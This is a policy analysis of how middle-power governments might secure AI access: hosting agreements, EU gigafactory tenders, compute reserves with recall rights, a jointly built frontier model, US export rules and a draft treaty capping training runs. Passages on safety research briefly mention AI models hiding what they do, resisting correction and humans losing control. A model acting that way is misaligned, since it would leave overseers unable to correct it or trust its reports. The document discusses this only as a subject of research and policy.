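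An open-weight model might do the same job more cheaply. ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business tasks and cost far less than American ones. But a country also needs somewhere to run its fallback model. The hosting agreement could let the government take over part of the site if the promised access ends, and run the national or open-weight model on the chips there. The agreement would have to bind the chips' owner as well as the AI company. Without this right, the government would need to own or rent spare capacity elsewhere.

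Leicht said in the interview that a model four months behind is little help if the danger is what others can do with a four-month lead. He also expects followers to fall further behind as companies stop releasing their best models, because a system that nobody outside the company can use is harder to copy. A reserve model could still keep hospitals and tax offices running.

### Forethought's wider plan

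Forethought treats hosting as one part of a larger plan. It wants middle powers to use American AI so widely that American AI companies would lose a great deal of business by cutting them off. Governments could also invest heavily in these companies once they list on the stock market, in return for guaranteed access, and support American foreign policy so that the US government has a reason to keep their countries strong.

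It also recommends having an alternative supplier, and identifies China as the only candidate. It says that if the United States refused access that middle powers needed for their security, they should be willing to turn to China and sell it chips and chip-making equipment. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what governments would consider today. Threatening to do so might anger the US government long before it secured any access. American export rules also apply to some chip-making equipment made abroad with US technology, as Brookings notes, so the sellers could face penalties.

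Forethought proposes that allies, at a later stage, demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States breaks its promise of access. It is hard to imagine this happening in practice, because the United States would have to accept a standing threat to some of its most valuable infrastructure, and a hacker or hostile state might find a way to trigger the destruction.

If middle powers still fell far behind, Forethought suggests they ask for superintelligence that refuses to help attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. It admits that a binding promise might require the United States to permanently give up military and political power to AI. Checking the AI's training would not be enough, because other governments would also have to know that Americans could not retrain or replace it. Forethought suggests that middle powers start by asking for transparency about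 how AI used by the US government is meant to behave.

One respondent to Forethought points out that Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm are registered in Britain, so the British government could take them over as a last resort. But taking over DeepMind might bring Britain little more than an office if the staff left and Google kept the computing capacity. Another respondent doubts that most middle powers could build data centres on the necessary scale, and asks whether they would act as a bloc or make separate deals. Separate deals seem more likely. Leicht observes that Britain, Japan and South Korea still feel fairly good about their relations with Washington, and an AI company can usually find another country to host its next site.

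Countries without much spare electricity can offer other things. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) urged middle powers to assess their options after Anthropic had given Mythos to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. One option is to develop specialised national strengths. Leicht advises governments to find an industry that cheap intelligence would make more valuable, and to use it in negotiations. Japan and South Korea, for example, are strong in robotics as well as having a place in the chip supply chain, and Germany has factories that could make what AI systems design. Such an industry would take the United States many years to replace, unlike a data centre.

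Governments can lose these strengths by selling them too early. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht advises governments to screen foreign investment strictly, because American buyers may understand what a robotics factory will be worth before its own government does. He also wants factories to be easier to connect to AI systems, since the United States would otherwise have more reason to rebuild the same industries at home.

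Leverage over the chip supply chain works slowly, whereas a company can switch off a model within a day. If South Korea stopped selling memory chips, American companies would probably feel it within months. Halting deliveries of Dutch lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because the machines already in use would keep making chips. Leicht therefore advises countries to negotiate as early as they can, since he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important.

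## Public computing capacity built before it is needed

A government that doesn't want to rely on a foreign company's chips in an emergency can pay for computing capacity at home beforehand. The European Union, for example, wants private consortia to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train and run very big models, and it will buy part of their computing time. The Commission announced the programme in February 2025 and was still waiting for bids at the start of December 2026.

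### The European plan

EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputing, sets out the terms in its *Tender Specifications* (2026). It measures a site's size in H100 equivalents, each being the work one Nvidia H100 chip can do, but it expects bidders to install newer chips. The table shows the minimum sizes and the maximum EU contribution.

| | Medium site | Large site | All seven |
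|---|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| H100 equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| H100 equivalents, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Power for computing, full size | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, both phases | €500 million | €1 billion | €5 billion |

A large gigafactory at full size would have about a third of the power of the 460 MW site in West Virginia that Anthropic has reportedly leased. All seven together would have about twice the power of that site. Their 600,000 chips would be a little over half of what the United States already had in October 2025, by the count Abecassis and colleagues used.

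EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU will pay no more than 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match its contribution. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives totals of up to €10 billion in public money and at least €20 billion in private investment.

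The consortium owns the site and pays to build and run it. In return for their money, public bodies get computing time for the site's first five years. In the first phase of a large site, the EU and member states would together spend €400 million, or €80 million a year. At the lease prices reported for Norway and West Virginia, and counting a euro as a dollar, that buys only about 5 or 6 MW. The gigafactories may charge less, but the public share of the first phase will be small.

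The public buyers also have a weak claim on the rest of the site. If they need a large block of chips at once, for example to train a model, the consortium must try to provide it "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". The consortium could therefore refuse during a shortage because commercial customers had already booked the chips.

The rules on foreign control are stricter. A company controlled from within the EU must lead each project, and staff in the EU must run the core systems. There is one large exception: big customers, including American cloud companies, may keep control over the capacity they rent and the services they sell on it. EuroHPC JU allows this because such customers make a new site profitable sooner. American companies could therefore end up deciding how most of the chips at a European-owned site are used.

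### Missed deadlines

Interest in the EU's AI gigafactories was high before anyone had to commit money. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, saying the Commission had expected four or five proposals in the first round and received 77. Formal bids were due on 12 November 2026. By 22 October none had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), and EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December.

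It has since extended the deadline again for both types of site. Bidders for large sites have until 30 December. Those for medium sites have until 4 February 2027, because member states needed more time for budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and start construction that year.

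The delays may stem from weak demand and uncertain funding, not just paperwork. In Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, three participants in the bidding process and industry experts say that few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models, and that only €1 billion of the promised €5 billion in EU money is available now. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments haven't agreed on. A consortium must therefore plan a full-size site while the public buyers have committed only to the first phase.

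One reported complaint looks weaker. The experts object to an equal split of computing between training and use, when demand is closer to 30% for training and 70% for use. But the 50/50 split in EuroHPC JU's terms applies only to the hours that public bodies buy at medium sites, and it is between tools for developers and ready-made AI services. Consortia can sell their other hours as they like.

### Britain's smaller machines

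Britain has taken a different approach with its AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers that researchers can apply to use. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025. It cost about £225 million, needs roughly 5 MW and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a processor of the H100 generation. A large gigafactory would have about seven times as many H100 equivalents in its first phase, and the West Virginia site has about 90 times the power.

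But Britain's Isambard-AI is already running. It opened about 20 months after the government announced the money, with one public funder and one university in charge. The government can decide who uses it without negotiating with commercial tenants. In January 2025, the government set a goal of expanding its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would hold about 109,000 chips, slightly more than one large gigafactory.

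### What sets the pace

A winning consortium has at most 18 months from signing its contract to open the first phase. If the first contracts are signed in March 2027, a site could open as late as September 2028, 43 months after the Commission's announcement. Construction and installation would take 18 of those months. Officials, banks and companies would have spent the other 25 setting rules, finding partners and arranging money, and a government could do most of this work before it needed the chips.

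Electricity is often the hardest part of the physical work, because a new site may need a substation and stronger power lines, and other projects are waiting to connect to the same grid. Portugal's government dealt with this early. On 26 November it made the country's bid a project of strategic national interest, which guarantees a connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes if Portugal wins (ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026)). That is enough for 150 MW of computing, with plenty left for cooling. The guarantee would be more useful if it still applied after a losing bid, because the site would then be ready for another buyer.

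A government can also secure permits before ordering any chips, by choosing a site, completing the environmental review and settling local objections. An old factory or a Bitcoin mine saves more time because it already has power, as at Tydal in Norway. A building costs more than permits, but far less than the equipment inside. At the rent reported for Tydal, 100 MW of powered space would cost about $220 million a year. Keeping such a site empty also ties up a grid connection that a hospital or steelworks might have used.

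Chips are harder to secure cheaply. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain hardware, but these are not orders. In a takeoff, the largest AI companies would want every new chip, and a government with a data centre but no chips would have to bid against them. A government could pay a deposit now for a place in the delivery queue, with the right to take whichever chip model the manufacturer is producing when its turn comes.

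Governments can also arrange the purchase of computing capacity in advance. Eighteen member states have signed a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC JU, and those that don't host a gigafactory can buy computing time from one under the same framework. Once the sites are running, a state that needs more capacity could sign a short additional contract instead of holding a new tender.

### When a reserve is worth the money

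Whether a government should go further and hold working chips in reserve depends on a simple comparison. It should do so if

yearly chance of a shortage × loss avoided in a shortage > yearly cost of holding the reserve

At the reported lease prices of $12.5 million to $16.3 million per MW, a 100 MW reserve costs $1.25 billion to $1.63 billion a year. If the chance of a shortage is 10% each year, the reserve would have to avoid at least $12.5 billion to $16.3 billion in losses per shortage to break even. With a 25% chance, it would have to avoid $5 billion to $6.5 billion.

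In the imaginary $3 trillion economy from the discussion of hosting deals, losing frontier models for six months costs $15 billion if they add 1% to output. An idle reserve would have to prevent nearly all of that loss to be worth its cost, and one 100 MW site is unlikely to do that. If the models add 10%, the loss is $150 billion, and the reserve needs to prevent only about a tenth of it. An idle reserve therefore makes sense mainly for a government that expects AI to become much more valuable within the life of the chips.

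### Renting it out with a right of recall

The government can cut the cost by renting the chips to businesses and keeping a contractual right to take them back. Tenants would want a discount for this risk. Suppose they pay 80% of the market price and the chips are rented out 90% of the time. The government then recovers 72% of its costs, and the 100 MW reserve costs it a net $350 million to $456 million a year. With a 10% chance of a shortage, the loss avoided has to be only $3.5 billion to $4.6 billion. (A six-month recall would also cost the government some rent, which adds about $50 million a year on average.)

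The right of recall has to be firmer than the best-efforts promise in the gigafactory terms. The contract should name the official who can use it, the events that justify it and how many hours tenants have to free the chips. It should bind any cloud company that rents part of the site and resells it. The government should practise a recall once a year with a small part of the capacity, because moving tenants' data off thousands of machines may take longer than the contract allows.

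A recall also hurts whoever was using the chips. If the tenants are local hospitals and manufacturers, the government gains capacity that its own economy loses, so the net benefit is smaller. Foreign tenants, or companies doing work that can wait, are better. But they may also be the hardest to remove in a takeoff, when a tenant could earn far more from the chips than it would pay in damages for refusing to leave. The site's operator must therefore be able to cut off a tenant's access without the tenant's cooperation.

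### Ageing chips

A reserve of chips goes out of date, unlike reserves of oil or grain, which keep most of their value in storage. Suppose that a 100 MW reserve would avoid losses of $20 billion when new, and assume that both this figure and the rent fall by 30% a year as better chips arrive. The table uses the lower lease price and a 10% yearly chance of a shortage.

| Year of the lease | Expected loss avoided | Cost if idle | Net cost if rented with recall |
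|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 billion | $1.25 billion | $0.35 billion |
| 2 | $1.40 billion | $1.25 billion | $0.62 billion |
| 3 | $0.98 billion | $1.25 billion | $0.81 billion |
| 4 | $0.69 billion | $1.25 billion | $0.94 billion |

The idle reserve stops being worthwhile after two years and the rented one after three. Over a full six-year lease, the idle reserve would cost $7.5 billion and avoid expected losses of $5.9 billion. The rented one would cost about $4.9 billion, or $6.3 billion at the higher lease price, so even its cost would be close to the losses avoided.

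A takeoff could slow this decline or reverse it. When chips are scarce, companies will pay well for old ones, and a better model gets more useful work out of the same hardware. But a government can't count on having that better model. Replacing the reserve in stages, for example a third every year or two, is safer than signing one long lease for everything. EuroHPC JU has partly protected its buyers by requiring that the second phase cost no more per unit of performance than the original bid.

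### What a government would run on it

A 100 MW site would support about 67,000 H100 equivalents at the gigafactories' ratio of power to chips. Essential services such as hospitals, benefits and tax collection should get access to these chips first. These services need steady capacity every day but can often use a weaker model, so they might take up only a modest part of the site.

Cyber defence needs much more computing capacity for short periods. When a new model can find software flaws that earlier ones missed, defenders have to find and fix those flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. Since AI already finds flaws faster than people can patch them, a government would want to use most of its extra capacity to write and test repairs. EuroHPC JU doesn't require gigafactories to handle classified information, so military networks and intelligence agencies would probably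 need a separate site.

Safety research can use whatever computing capacity is left over. Researchers would test whether models follow instructions, hide what they are doing or resist correction, and would try out ways to control them. This is a good everyday use for a reserve because most of the work can stop for a week if hospitals need the chips. But if the following analysis is right, postponing it until a takeoff is well under way would be a mistake.

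### How much compute safety research should get

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one AI company during an 18-month takeoff. The company starts with 50% of its compute going to research that makes models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator wants to reduce the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, but can take only a limited amount of service away from customers and can't delay any stage of progress by more than 12 months.

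At any moment, the risk in the model is

(risk from time spent at the current capability + risk from each gain in capability × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in that stock halves all later risk. Slower AI progress gives this knowledge more time to build up, but the world also spends longer with dangerous models. Because extra compute has diminishing returns, halving capability research's share of compute delays the end of the takeoff by only 4.1 months, and doubling safety research's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning about safety by about a fifth.

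In the main scenario, the regulator can take 11.5% of the services that customers would have received during the takeoff. This raises safety research from 5% of compute to a constant share of almost 15%. Using more of the safety compute early works better, because early knowledge reduces all later risk. With this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point.

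These percentages follow from the assumptions. The 75% figure and the 18-month takeoff come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario. The conclusion about whether to take compute from customers or from capability research is also fragile. Taking it from customers is cheaper only if they could use more than 63.5% of the company's chips once the takeoff ends. In one leading company's accounts, at most 27% of compute spending goes to serving paying customers. Using those accounts, Gan finds that taking compute from capability research is cheaper.

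Gan doesn't consider a public reserve, which would add safety compute without taking it from either group. The reserve would be small compared with a leading company's total. If a company with 5 GW raised the share it uses for safety from 5% to 15%, that would add 500 MW, five times the reserve in the example above. Public researchers would also need access to the company's strongest models, or their findings might not apply to the systems that matter most.

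The advice on timing still seems useful to governments. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also speeds up capabilities. A ministry could therefore set aside part of a reserve for safety work now, before researchers agree on which methods are best.

### Chips without a strong model

More chips let a government run more copies of a model or give each copy more attempts at a problem. This helps only if the model can sometimes succeed. If it solves a task with probability *q* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 10% of the time therefore has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Someone must also be able to recognise the right answer, which is easier for a software repair than for strategic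 advice.

A gigafactory won't necessarily come with a strong model. EuroHPC JU expects the sites to offer ready-made services based on open or commercial models, but doesn't guarantee that these will include the best commercial models. An order like the one in June could also stop any service an American company operates there, so the reserve needs a tested model that the government can run itself. Several countries could pool their chips to train a shared model, but that is a much larger project.

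### The American chip rule of November 2026

Nearly all of these plans depend on American chips, and the United States has tightened its control over how buyers use them. On 16 November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, released a rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, and it took effect three days later.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 chips, which is less than 1% of the capacity of a full-size gigafactory. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that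 the limit applies to the combined computing of linked sites and includes work done for a restricted company through an intermediary.

An allied government that builds a reserve for its own use can still buy the chips, but it will face more trouble if it rents them out. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, and treats missing information as a warning sign. The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a foreign site later starts serving a restricted company above the limit, its operator needs an American licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get one.

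A reserve with a right of recall will therefore have fewer possible tenants, and perhaps lower rents. Gigafactories already have to screen their users for European security reasons, so they could add the American checks to the same process. Smaller public sites would have to set up a screening process.

The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS can add other countries to the list. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts roughly 40 other countries that already needed licences. American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt if they report to BIS, so the quickest way for Brazil to get more chips may now be to let an American cloud company own them. That gives the government less control in an emergency. If Brazil wants its own reserve, it should apply for the licence well before it needs the capacity.

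WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority to regulate foreign companies that rent out computing power. The June order raised the same doubt, because BIS had previously advised that remote use wasn't an export. A court might eventually strike down part of the rule, but a foreign operator that ignored it in the meantime could lose its supply of new chips.

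The rule did remove one possible obstacle for allied governments that want to run a licensed copy of a closed model on their own chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which included a standing control on exporting the weights of advanced models. BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and it can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did in June.

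## A frontier model built jointly by several middle powers

Governments that don't want to depend on buying access could train a frontier model together. The fullest proposal is the Oxford memo of November 2025, written by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and 28 others. A shorter version of the argument, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, proposes that the members share the cost of training and each pay for their own inference.

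### Members, money and rights

Abecassis and colleagues call the candidate members "bridge powers", meaning countries that have good researchers, data and computing infrastructure but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They don't list the members. Some states would be founders, and others could join on looser terms, for example as research partners.

In *The Moonshot*, an essay written days after the June export order, Leicht (2026) would start the coalition with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would join reliably, because they need American security guarantees. Without those three, the coalition would lack South Korea's memory chips and much of Britain's AI talent.

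In the memo's plan, member governments oversee the project and appointed managers run it. Most researchers work at a few core sites. Members contribute money, chips, data or staff, as they do at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Their rights to use the model could depend on how much they contribute. The founders would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally for all members or publish it. The memo assumes licensing, but only as an illustration.

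If a central operator in France ran the model, the other members would depend on France instead of the United States. To be sure of access in a crisis, each member would need its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run it. But every copy is another target for thieves, and the memo says little about security except that national security should affect who takes part. Leicht would involve the members' security services from the start.

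On staffing, Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count includes a Canadian who has worked at an American company for ten years and doesn't want to leave. Citations also reflect published work, whereas Leicht thinks the project would mainly need people who know the leading companies' unpublished methods. He warns that hiring them will become less useful as companies restrict what each employee knows.

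### Getting close to the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues do not think the coalition has to match American spending. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which built models somewhat below the frontier for much less money. The coalition would not have to earn a quick profit, and it could bet on new algorithms, share the cost of expert-labeled training data, and concentrate on reliability, which banks and hospitals may value more than a slightly higher test score.

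Leicht thinks cheap Chinese models are misleading about the cost. The published figures usually cover only the final training run, not the earlier experiments or the AI agents that now do much of a developer's work. If a better method exists, he expects a company with more chips to find it first. The memo's weaker claim, that a coalition could gain influence without leading, is easier to defend, but influence alone would not protect a country from being cut off.

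### From tens of billions to $500 billion

The memo projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, excluding staff, and says the infrastructure will cost tens of billions. It gives no total budget. Leicht estimates about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips in data centres drawing 5–6 GW | $275–300 billion |
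| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other help for those who lose out | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

The two estimates differ mainly because the memo prices individual training runs and computing clusters, while Leicht prices a whole company that can keep producing frontier models. Even a new leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028 would cost only about $40 billion on the memo's projections.

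Leicht's largest item looks reasonable, since it comes to roughly $50 billion per GW, about what four years of capacity would cost at the lease price reported for Norway. Some smaller items are less convincing. He allows $25 billion to buy about half of the middle powers' AI sector, but UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026) puts the value of Mistral alone at €21 billion. He also budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, though at the salaries he gives they would cost $3–5 billion. He says his numbers could be off by a lot and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude.

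Both estimates now look low. When the memo came out, American technology companies were expected to spend over $300 billion in 2025. The five largest spenders are now on course to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Leicht's project would spend about $125 billion a year, or 18% of the 2026 figure. This comparison is a little unfair to the coalition, because part of the American spending goes to serving billions of customers.

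A single developer is a better benchmark because Leicht sized the project to match one American developer's planned capacity. Anthropic has reportedly arranged up to 8.5 GW from Amazon and Google, and matching that would raise the total to about $640 billion. In his interview with Reed (2026), Leicht expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would put it at a similar figure today, roughly $600 billion.

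Several rich countries could together afford to build a frontier model. Leicht compares the cost to special debt packages that Germany has taken on before. But he told Reed that probably no treasury would happily pay its share, because the project has no business case and the United States could disrupt it.

### American chips and coding agents

According to a footnote in the memo, the plan assumes continued access to American hardware, and ending that dependence would require investment in domestic chips. This is a weak response to the problem of dependence, since a country that fears losing American models should also fear losing American chips.

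Even with a friendly US government, a newcomer with $300 billion might have to wait for chips. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* projects that AI chips will take 90% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's chips. Nvidia and the big cloud companies hold multi-year contracts for this output and for memory.

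Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, the coalition would restrict the lithography machines and materials that American chip companies need, and memory too if South Korea had joined. Nvidia, which prefers to have many customers, would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet, because it uses up leverage that could otherwise secure access to American models.

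The shield also has a practical problem. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe and sells those machines almost entirely to the United States and East Asia, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). To put pressure on Nvidia, the Dutch government would have to stop ASML from supplying its main customers, including those in Taiwan and South Korea, which have done nothing wrong. Congress is also preparing to tighten limits on ASML's sales to China, despite Dutch and French objections.

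The project would also need American coding agents, at least until it had built its own. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models to develop rival ones. He hopes another company would sell access in the first year or so, before the US government began to take the project seriously.

### Starting behind

Leicht thinks the project could release a frontier model about two years after its launch if things go well. If governments agreed in early 2027, the release could come in 2029. By then, at the current rate, the length of tasks AI models can complete would have doubled six times.

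To catch up, the coalition would have to improve faster than the leaders. Followers can often do this because copying takes fewer resources than inventing, but copying gets harder once companies keep their best systems to themselves. In a takeoff, the leaders would also have better AI doing their research. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a six-month lag means a 2.8-fold difference in task length. If it doubles every two months, the same lag means an eightfold difference.

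Abecassis and colleagues argue that the same danger is a reason to start now, while a coalition can still afford the training costs. A failed project would still leave trained people, data and chips, but these would be a poor return on $500 billion.

### Speed of decisions

The memo proposes giving the managers operational freedom to avoid slow decision-making. This should help once the project exists, but the governments would first have to agree on who pays, who hosts the sites and who leads. The memo also relies on Europe's delayed gigafactories for much of the project's computing capacity, but even all seven at full size would use less than a fifth of the power in Leicht's plan.

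Each treasury will probably want some of the investment at home, which makes agreement harder. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculated that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than doubling its electricity price would, so accepting expensive power to get a site sooner would be worthwhile. Leicht points out that Germany built gas terminals within ten months in 2022, though that was one government acting in an emergency.

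Leicht suggests that each member appoint a senior official, with a small expert staff, to handle all dealings with the project, so that governments and engineers don't get in each other's way. He would also make members pay most of their share at the start and forfeit it if they left, which would discourage them from accepting individual offers from the United States. Such offers could appeal even to his core group, which includes Canada. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that Canada responded favourably to the idea of such a coalition at the G7 summit in June.

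### Another developer in the race

Although a new frontier developer could push the existing ones to go faster and take more risks, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a joint project would have the opposite effect. They expect researchers who worry about safety to prefer a publicly accountable project, so companies would have to improve their practices to keep staff. They also think that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else.

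The talent argument is plausible while companies need human researchers, but a takeoff would weaken it. The argument about sharing also implies a risk, since a group that struggles to withhold a useful model may also struggle to withhold a dangerous one. Washington would notice this risk, and Leicht asks why officials who feared a jailbreak of Fable 5 would export the chips for a European version they couldn't control.

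How much the project worsened the race would depend on how capable its models were. American companies would have little reason to speed up if the coalition stayed a year behind them, but they would face more pressure if it caught up, and any agreement to slow down would then need another party. The coalition could reduce this risk by committing at its founding to accept any limits and inspections that the United States and China agree to for themselves.

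### A model six months behind as insurance

Leicht argues that a model which trails the frontier is useless as insurance. If the United States withholds its best models and those models determine economic and military power, having the second-best model doesn't help. If the United States allows access, importing its models is cheaper than building one.

This leaves out the cases in between, such as an order like the one in June that covered every American model for a few months. In that case, a joint model six months behind would keep essential services running, as a national reserve model would. It would be much less useful for defending against attackers who had the newest models, or for manufacturers whose American competitors had them. In a takeoff, more and more of the important uses would depend on having the newest models.

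The price is also high for that protection. Suppose the members have a combined output of $30 trillion, ten times the imaginary economy used earlier, and face a 10% chance each year of a six-month cut-off. Spending $125 billion a year is worthwhile only if

10% × 0.5 years × share of output lost × $30 trillion > $125 billion

The share would have to exceed 8.3%. If cut-offs lasted two years, 2.1% would be enough. Both figures assume that the joint model makes up for the whole loss, and they double if it makes up for half. Only losses that a free open-weight model could not have prevented count. So a joint model makes sense as insurance against a long exclusion from very valuable AI, at a time when good open-weight models are no longer available. It would not protect its members for about the first two years, but they would own a company that might be worth a great deal.

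Middle powers have cheaper options than the full project. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises Leicht's essay but worries that the project's cost could become an excuse for doing nothing. Brookings suggests that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than cost. A shared model for those uses could be worth having even if it trailed the frontier.

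### What governments have done

No group of governments has adopted the blueprint. The closest effort is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint laboratory for frontier models that should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

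Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* describes a structure similar to the memo's, in which a consortium of the member states will pool public computing capacity and own a non-profit company. The company will hire the researchers and choose the projects. Other states can join later.

The French presidency puts the cost of the project's first phase at just over €1 billion, about one five-hundredth of the total for Leicht's plan. Private partners are providing €800 million of the first phase's funding over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The American chip company AMD is one of the main partners. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running non-stop. That is roughly twice as many chips as Britain's Isambard-AI has, and less than half a percent of the number in Leicht's plan.

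EFAI also has different goals. It will study models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science. This work may produce good research but is unlikely to give its members a substitute for Claude or ChatGPT soon. Leicht had complained in June that the European Commission was watering down its plans for a frontier AI initiative.

Most other public money is going to industry or to national companies. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU countries plan to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany agreed in February to cooperate more closely on AI, and that in October Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for like-minded countries to build and govern the technology together. However, Canada's largest recent commitment is a $1.6 billion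 investment in the Canadian developer Cohere (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

EFAI could still grow into something larger, since the consortium gives governments a legal way to pool chips. Its founders want open science but haven't yet set the licences for its models or their weights. They should settle this before the laboratory has a model worth stealing, because members will find it harder to agree once they know who would gain.

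## Verifying limits on AI development

Governments that agree to limit AI development will each want evidence that the others are complying. Verification provides this evidence through technical or physical checks, instead of relying on declarations. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, partly because China might continue if the US paused. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring AI chips, includes his answer.

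The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival, has drafted a complete treaty to limit AI development. The Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western AI scientists together, has instead published a paper on which safety promises the United States and China could check.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

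*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop AI from becoming more capable until people know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. The main limits apply to the size of a training run, measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the computers perform.

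| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Only with approved methods and the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

People could keep using existing models under the ban. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover a new training run of that size. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

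Within 120 days, each government would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared site. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would continuously check what the chips were doing, and operators would have to switch off any that the inspectors couldn't check. Britain's Isambard-AI and every European gigafactory would need inspectors.

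The draft also restricts research, because better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computation. The restrictions would cover research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, and faster AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. But AI agents now do a growing part of this research, and inspectors would learn little about the agents' work by interviewing engineers, so they would also need the agents' logs.

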